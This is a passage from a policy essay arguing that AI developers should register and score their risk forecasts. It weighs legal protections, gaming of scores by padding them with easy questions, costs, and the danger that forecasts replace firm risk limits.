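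Legislators could reduce the fear of lawsuits. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can report errors to designated safety organisations, and courts generally can't force the hospitals to hand over those reports. A similar law could protect forecasts that an AI developer registered with a regulator before the outcome was known. A serious drawback is that people harmed by a model might lose evidence that the company foresaw the danger. A narrower law could protect the forecasts but not the test results behind them, or withdraw the protection if the company ignored its own warning.

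Chakravorti has proposed that AI companies publish a second prospectus, about the risks to the public. He compares it to the original prospectus, which came out of the railway manias. If governments require one, it would be a natural place for dated probabilities, and the rules could protect honest forecasts from the start. Without such protection, companies would probably hedge with "could" as often as they do in the first prospectus.

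### The case against keeping score

The best argument against tracking forecasts is that the events people care about most are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored, and skill at forecasting smaller questions may not carry over to them. A good score could then do harm if executives used it to persuade a regulator to trust their estimate of a catastrophic risk.

Scores are also easy to manipulate. Suppose a company has made ten difficult forecasts with an average penalty of 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. It then gives a 99% chance to each of 90 near-certain events, such as the office being open on Monday, and all of them happen. Its average penalty falls to about 0.025, although it is no better at difficult forecasts. An outside group could prevent this by choosing the questions, or by comparing the company's score with that of a simple forecast on the same questions, but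 both take work.

The direct cost of keeping score is probably small. If 200 employees each spent half an hour a month on forecasts, that would be 1,200 hours a year, or about two-thirds of one full-time job. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic earns over $6.6 million a year per employee. Even at that generous rate, the time would be worth $4.4 million, about 0.01% of the company's annual revenue. Writing good questions and judging the outcomes would take perhaps a few more full-time jobs. Senior people's attention is scarcer, and the forecasts would be wasted effort if no decision-maker read them.

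A more fundamental objection is that forecasting can become a substitute for caution. An executive who hears that a model has only a 3% chance of causing a disaster may feel free to release it, even if a 3% risk is far too high. A perfect calibration record wouldn't improve that decision, because a forecast only estimates how likely the harm is. Someone still has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to avoid setting a limit.

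These objections are much stronger against a public league table than against a private list. A developer could avoid most of the gaming with little effort if it sealed 50 forecasts a quarter, let an outsider choose half the questions, and kept the scores out of promotion decisions. Within a year, it might learn whether staff who say they are "90% sure" a safeguard will be ready on time are right 90% of the time or 60%. It would still learn almost nothing about how well it predicts catastrophes.
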